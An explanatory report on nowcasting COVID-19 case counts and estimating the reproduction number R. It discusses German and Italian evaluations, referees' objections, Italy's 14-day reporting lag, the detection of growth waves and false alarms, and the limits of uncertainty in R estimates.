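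Delays didn't vary much that winter, except in the week ending 14 January 2024, when the first counts for the last two days were unusually low. Every method that scaled them up, including the additive model, gave nowcasts that were too low. The forecast was unaffected because it didn't use those counts. Mellor and colleagues also tried averaging the forecast, epinowcast and the additive model. The average scored 2.6 over the whole winter, slightly worse than the additive model alone, but it avoided the worst of the January error. It may suit an agency that fears a sudden reporting failure more than a small loss of accuracy in ordinary weeks.

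### What the referees questioned

Several objections in the published referees' reports on the paper by Johnson and colleagues concern changing delays. One referee, Giorgio Guzzetta, a co-author of the Italian study by Bizzotto and colleagues, asked why the method didn't use the variation in delays over time and between age groups, which the paper's own charts showed clearly. Johnson and colleagues replied that the package re-estimates the curve from the latest data for each nowcast, and that a shorter window makes it adapt faster. That is a fair answer for gradual changes, but it doesn't help with a week like the one in January, when the newest counts were wrong before a window of any length could reflect the change.

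Guzzetta also worried that the chain ladder might build up errors at long delays as it works through the columns. The researchers replied that they had tried a range of delays and seen no sign of this. Guzzetta thought the differences between versions of the method were minimal, which is reasonable for most of the overall scores in the table above, but not for the national curve applied to young children.

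Sandra Flores Alvarado, a biostatistician at the University of Chile, objected that the method treats its estimated delays as fixed, although reporting in a real outbreak is erratic. Johnson and colleagues pointed out that users can estimate the spread from another outbreak or widen it by hand if they expect more disruption than in the recent past. She also noted that the German test used seven-day totals, which smooth out the daily noise and weekend effects that complicate nowcasting. Johnson and colleagues kept the totals because German policy relied on them, but added her point to the paper's limitations.

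After the revision in February 2026, Guzzetta no longer saw major problems with the analysis, but he still said the paper claimed too much. Before recommending the method for practical use, he wanted a test that simulated real-time conditions. Nobody had systematically archived the daily versions of the German reporting triangle, so Johnson and colleagues had used a cleaned version prepared afterwards. They acknowledge that old data may not fully reflect how a method performs while reporting is changing. A cleaned triangle could leave out mistaken entries like Bremen's, which the teams in the original study had to nowcast before anyone knew they were wrong.

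## Estimating the reproduction number from incomplete data: Italy, 2020 to 2021

Italy kept the daily versions of its COVID-19 data, so Bizzotto and colleagues could test nowcasts on the data officials had at the time, including mistaken entries. They judged the nowcasts by how well they estimated the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each case infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1, so governments watched it closely when deciding whether to tighten or loosen restrictions.

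### Calculating R from case counts

Merler, in *Monitoraggio di COVID-19 in Italia*, a set of slides for Italy's regional authorities, builds up the calculation in steps. Suppose people can infect others only on the day after their own infection. Everyone infected on day 6 then caught the disease from someone infected on day 5, and R on day 6 is C(6)/C(5). If people are equally infectious on each of the next two days, the bottom of the fraction becomes the average of C(4) and C(5). In general,

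R(t) = C(t) / [φ(1) × C(t − 1) + φ(2) × C(t − 2) + …]

where φ(s) is the share of a person's transmission that happens s days after infection. This is the renewal equation from the previous models, rearranged to give R. It needs only cases from day t and earlier, which is one reason *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* recommends it for real-time use.

The Italian researchers used onset dates instead of infection dates. For φ they used the serial interval, the time from one patient's first symptoms to the first symptoms of someone that patient infects. In Lombardy it averaged 6.7 days. Because symptoms take about five days to appear, an R for cases with onset on 16 March describes infections from around 11 March.

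Because R fluctuates from day to day, Guzzetta and Merler (2020) average it over seven days in *Stime della trasmissibilità di SARS-CoV-2 in Italia*. They count people who caught the virus in another region or abroad as possible sources of infection, but not as local infections.

### Why missing recent cases lower R

A constant under-count leaves R accurate because it reduces the number of new infections and the number of people who caused them by the same proportion. In Merler's example, one person with symptoms infects four others and one without symptoms infects two, so R is 6/2, or 3. If half of the new infections cause symptoms and the authorities record only those, the data show one case followed by three. R is still 3, even though one person appears to have infected all three.

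Reporting delays are different because they remove more cases from the top of the fraction than from the bottom. The uncorrected estimate is

uncorrected R = R × (share of day t's cases reported) / (average share reported for the earlier cases that could have infected them)

On day 7 of the invented outbreak, the database held 40% of that day's cases. If people are equally infectious on the two days after onset, the possible sources of infection are the 440 cases from days 5 and 6. The database held 352 of these, or 80%. The uncorrected R is therefore half the true value (40% divided by 80%). The table compares it with R calculated from the nowcasts of 204, 239 and 300.

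| | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R from today's snapshot | 1.33 | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| R from the nowcasts | 1.33 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.35 |
| R from the final counts | 1.33 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.36 |

Without correction, the outbreak seems to come under control on day 6, when each case is in fact infecting about 1.3 people.

The bias in R is usually smaller than the share of missing cases, because some of the earlier cases are missing too. The seven-day average reduces it further by including older, more complete days. In Italy, R for an onset date with 90% of its cases reported was typically about 4% too low.

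### Italy's official 14-day lag

Merler told the regions that they could not estimate R in real time unless they filled in the missing data statistically, sped up reporting enormously or agreed on what the estimates meant. He advised giving no estimates for the most recent 10 to 15 days.

The official method followed that advice. Each week, Guzzetta and Merler compared recent versions of the database to find the latest onset date with at least 90% of its cases reported, and gave the authorities their estimate of R for that date. According to Bizzotto and colleagues, the official estimates referred to 14 days before the reporting date. With the incubation period included, those estimates described transmission almost three weeks before the reporting date.

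The figure in the national health institute (ISS) bulletins was even older because it averaged R over 14 days. The bulletin of 23 September 2022, in ISS's *Press Release No. 65/2022* (2022), gave an average for 31 August to 13 September.

Guzzetta and Merler also used nowcasts to calculate an "augmented" R for more recent dates. National and regional authorities saw it in their weekly reports alongside the official figure, with a warning that it was much less reliable.

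The lag became a political issue once the figures affected people's lives. *COVID-19 response* (Riccardo, Guzzetta and colleagues, 2021) describes the weekly risk assessments that Italy made for each of its 21 regions and autonomous provinces. The warning signs included an R above 1, rising case numbers and full hospital beds. From November 2020 to May 2021, a higher risk rating automatically brought tighter restrictions by law. Critics in the media said both the assessments and R were too delayed, and interest groups took legal action, but neither had changed a published rating by the time Riccardo and colleagues wrote. They add that R carried very little weight in the ratings.

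### Accuracy on 551 reporting dates

Bizzotto and colleagues calculated R from each daily snapshot between 29 June 2020 and 31 December 2021, once from the raw counts and once from nowcasts based on an average of 30 recent completed curves. They compared both with a reference R for the same onset date, calculated from the database of 5 April 2023, when the counts had stopped changing.

For each snapshot, they took R at the most recent onset date that had reached a chosen level of completeness, from 10% to 90%. A lower level gives a more recent estimate based on less complete data. Italy's median lag was 13 days for 90% completeness, 8 for 70% and 6 for 50%.

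At 90% completeness, the median error in R was 0.042 without correction and 0.017 with nowcasting. At 70%, it was 0.116 without correction and 0.032 with nowcasting. An error of 0.116 is large enough to matter for policy, because it would make an R of 1.1 look like 0.98. The uncorrected estimates were almost always too low, whereas the nowcasts were too low on only about half the dates.

These results support the official 14-day lag for uncorrected data, since shortening it by five days would have nearly tripled the error. But they suggest that the warning about the augmented R was too cautious, at least for national figures, because a nowcast for 8 days ago was typically more accurate than an uncorrected estimate for 13 days ago.

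However, the two estimates were about equally far off on the quarter of dates when each did worst. The error on those dates exceeded 0.068 for the 8-day nowcast and 0.066 for the 13-day uncorrected estimate.

Nowcasts for even more recent dates were less accurate. When the data were 10% complete, about 3 days after onset, the median error was 0.115, about the same as for an uncorrected estimate 8 days after onset.

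### Five periods of growth

An agency mainly needs to know when an epidemic has started to grow. Bizzotto and colleagues counted growth as starting on the first of at least three consecutive days with R above 1, and ending on the last day before R stayed below 1 for at least seven consecutive days. Italy had five such periods lasting more than 15 days, according to the reference R. The table shows how many days each estimate took to detect each period.

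| Period of growth | Uncorrected, 90% complete | Nowcast, 90% complete | Nowcast, 70% complete | Nowcast, 50% complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second wave, 7 September – 12 November 2020 | 23 | 20 | 17 | 27 |
| Christmas, 22 December 2020 – 6 January 2021 | 16 | 14 | 8 | 6 days before the start |
| Alpha variant, 3 February – 16 March 2021 | 30 | 14 | 7 | 4 days before the start |
| Summer, 1 July – 22 August 2021 | 14 | 13 | 8 | 6 |
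| Delta, then Omicron, from 15 October 2021 | 13 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

The uncorrected estimates at 90% completeness took 13 to 30 days. They detected the Christmas resurgence on 7 January, the day after it ended.

Nowcasting at the same level of completeness allowed detection only one to three days sooner in four of the five periods, because the estimate still referred to an onset date almost two weeks old. In the fifth, the Alpha wave, it allowed detection 16 days sooner. R was probably only slightly above 1 in the first weeks of that wave, so a downward bias of 4% could have hidden the growth by turning, for example, an R of 1.03 into 0.99.

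At 70% completeness, the nowcasts took 7 to 17 days. The paper's main result is that this was 6 to 23 days sooner than the uncorrected estimates at 90% completeness, but the gain was 23 days only in the Alpha wave. It was 6 days in three other periods and 8 days at Christmas. In every period except the second wave, the nowcasts took 7 or 8 days, which is about as fast as they could be because they cover people who fell ill about 8 days earlier.

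Using more recent data without correcting them was a poor alternative. At 70% completeness, the uncorrected estimates missed the Christmas resurgence and took 31 days to detect the second wave, 8 days longer than at 90%. At 50%, they missed three of the five periods.

### Early warnings and false alarms

At 50% completeness, the nowcasts flagged the Christmas and Alpha periods before they began, but these early warnings were errors. An estimate at 50% completeness describes people who fell ill about six days earlier, so the Christmas warning of 16 December was based on onsets around 10 December. By the reference R, sustained growth didn't start until 22 December, so the nowcast was too high and the growth that followed was a coincidence.

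The nowcasts at 50% completeness signalled growth from 2 July to 13 August 2020 that the reference R doesn't show. Case numbers were low, which makes estimates of R erratic. Outdated estimates of reporting delays may also have contributed. On 2 July, the nowcasts relied on delays for people who had fallen ill between 4 May and 2 June. If reporting had since become faster, the estimates of R would have been too high.

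The same level of completeness also gave the slowest nowcast of the second wave, 27 days after it began. So accepting less complete data brought false alarms without reliably giving earlier warnings. Bizzotto and colleagues report no false period at 70%, so that threshold looks like the best compromise. But five periods and one false alarm are little evidence for choosing a threshold, and an agency in 2020 would have had to choose without that evidence.

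Part of the delay would remain even if every case were reported immediately. Parag and Donnelly (2022), in *Fundamental limits on inferring epidemic resurgence in real time*, show that the standard deviation of an estimate of R is at best about

√(R/λ)

where λ is the number of cases expected over the averaging period if R were exactly 1. If R is 1.1 and λ is 100, the standard deviation is about 0.10, so the growth is hard to distinguish from chance. If λ is 10,000, it is about 0.01.

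A new wave usually starts when cases are low and λ is small, while governments usually impose restrictions when cases are high. In simulations of five diseases with perfect reporting, Parag and Donnelly found that detecting a resurgence took at least 5 to 10 times as long as detecting that an epidemic had come under control. The delay was roughly one generation time, the average time between one infection and the next, which for COVID-19 in Italy was about a week. They conclude that early action may often be justified despite the risk of false alarms, although the decision also depends on how much harm the restrictions cause.

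In the summer of 2020, small local clusters repeatedly moved the risk ratings of some Italian regions from low to moderate and back. Riccardo and colleagues say the ratings were consistent with the data, but some experts saw them as false alarms and began to distrust the method.

Health agencies could soften the trade-off by publishing the probability that an epidemic is growing instead of only whether R is above 1. The US CDC sorts this probability into categories, according to *A vision for estimation of the instantaneous reproductive number* (Milando, Vega Yon and colleagues, 2026). An uncertain nowcast could then prompt closer monitoring without immediately triggering restrictions.

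A national R can also miss growth confined to one place. If a region responsible for 10% of transmission has an R of 1.5 and the rest of the country has 0.9, the national figure is 0.96. *The R = 1 threshold can misclassify epidemic stability* argues that such averaging often hides early signs of resurgence, and proposes replacing R with a different statistic, E.

### Uncertainty, small regions and the first wave

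Bizzotto and colleagues also checked how often each estimate fell within the 95% interval of the reference R. At 90% completeness, the nowcasts fell within it on only 26% of dates and the uncorrected estimates on 9%. At 70% completeness, the nowcasts fell within it on 20% of dates.

These percentages make the nowcasts look worse than they were, because Italy had so many cases that the reference interval was usually very narrow, and an estimate only 2% off could fall outside it. The percentages still show that the interval around R on the day of publication can be badly misleading if it ignores the uncertainty in the nowcast.

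The main Italian analysis compared only the mean estimates, so it doesn't show whether the nowcasts' uncertainty ranges were reliable. As with forecasts, treating nowcast counts as real data makes the range for R too narrow. *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* avoided this by calculating R from the full range of possible counts in its Bayesian nowcast. Its 95% intervals contained the R later calculated from complete data about as often as intended. Models that estimate R and reporting delays together, such as the one by Lison and colleagues, also include the uncertainty in the counts in their estimates of R.

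The reference R isn't necessarily the true R. It is calculated with the same formula and serial interval as the estimates being tested, so the test measures only the error caused by incomplete data. Brockhaus, Wolffram and colleagues (2023), in *Why are different estimates of the effective reproductive number so different?*, compared eight research groups' estimates for Germany, which used average generation times from 3.6 to 10.3 days. They found that such choices could affect R at least as much as the statistical method.

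The differences could be large enough to confuse politicians. On 27 October 2020, Bavaria's governor cited an R of 0.57 for his state, and the opposition called for looser restrictions. The national public health institute's estimate that day was 0.9. The lower figure came from the group that assumed the longest generation time, and a longer assumed time pushes estimates of R further from 1. A wrong generation time has much less effect on the estimate when R is close to 1, so the Italian detection dates should depend less on this assumption than the values of R do.

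Estimates of R are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe R directly, and Milando and colleagues note that researchers haven't agreed on how to score them. They suggest using each estimate to forecast the next generation of cases and scoring the forecast. But Brockhaus and colleagues point out that errors in R and in the generation time can cancel out and still give a good forecast.

A bigger limitation for Italian policy is that the test used only national data, while the restrictions depended on regional assessments. Estimates of both R and the consolidation function would have been noisier in a small region, so the national results probably overstate how well nowcasting would have worked there.

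Bizzotto and colleagues could not test nowcasting on the first wave, because the regions weren't yet collecting data consistently and the share of infections they detected was changing rapidly. Transmission also changed quickly in the weeks around the March 2020 lockdown, when R fell from about 3 to nearly 0.6 in almost every region, according to Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *R0 and Rt* (2020). Bizzotto and colleagues argue that countries could start nowcasting sooner in the next pandemic if they agreed in advance on how to collect the data.
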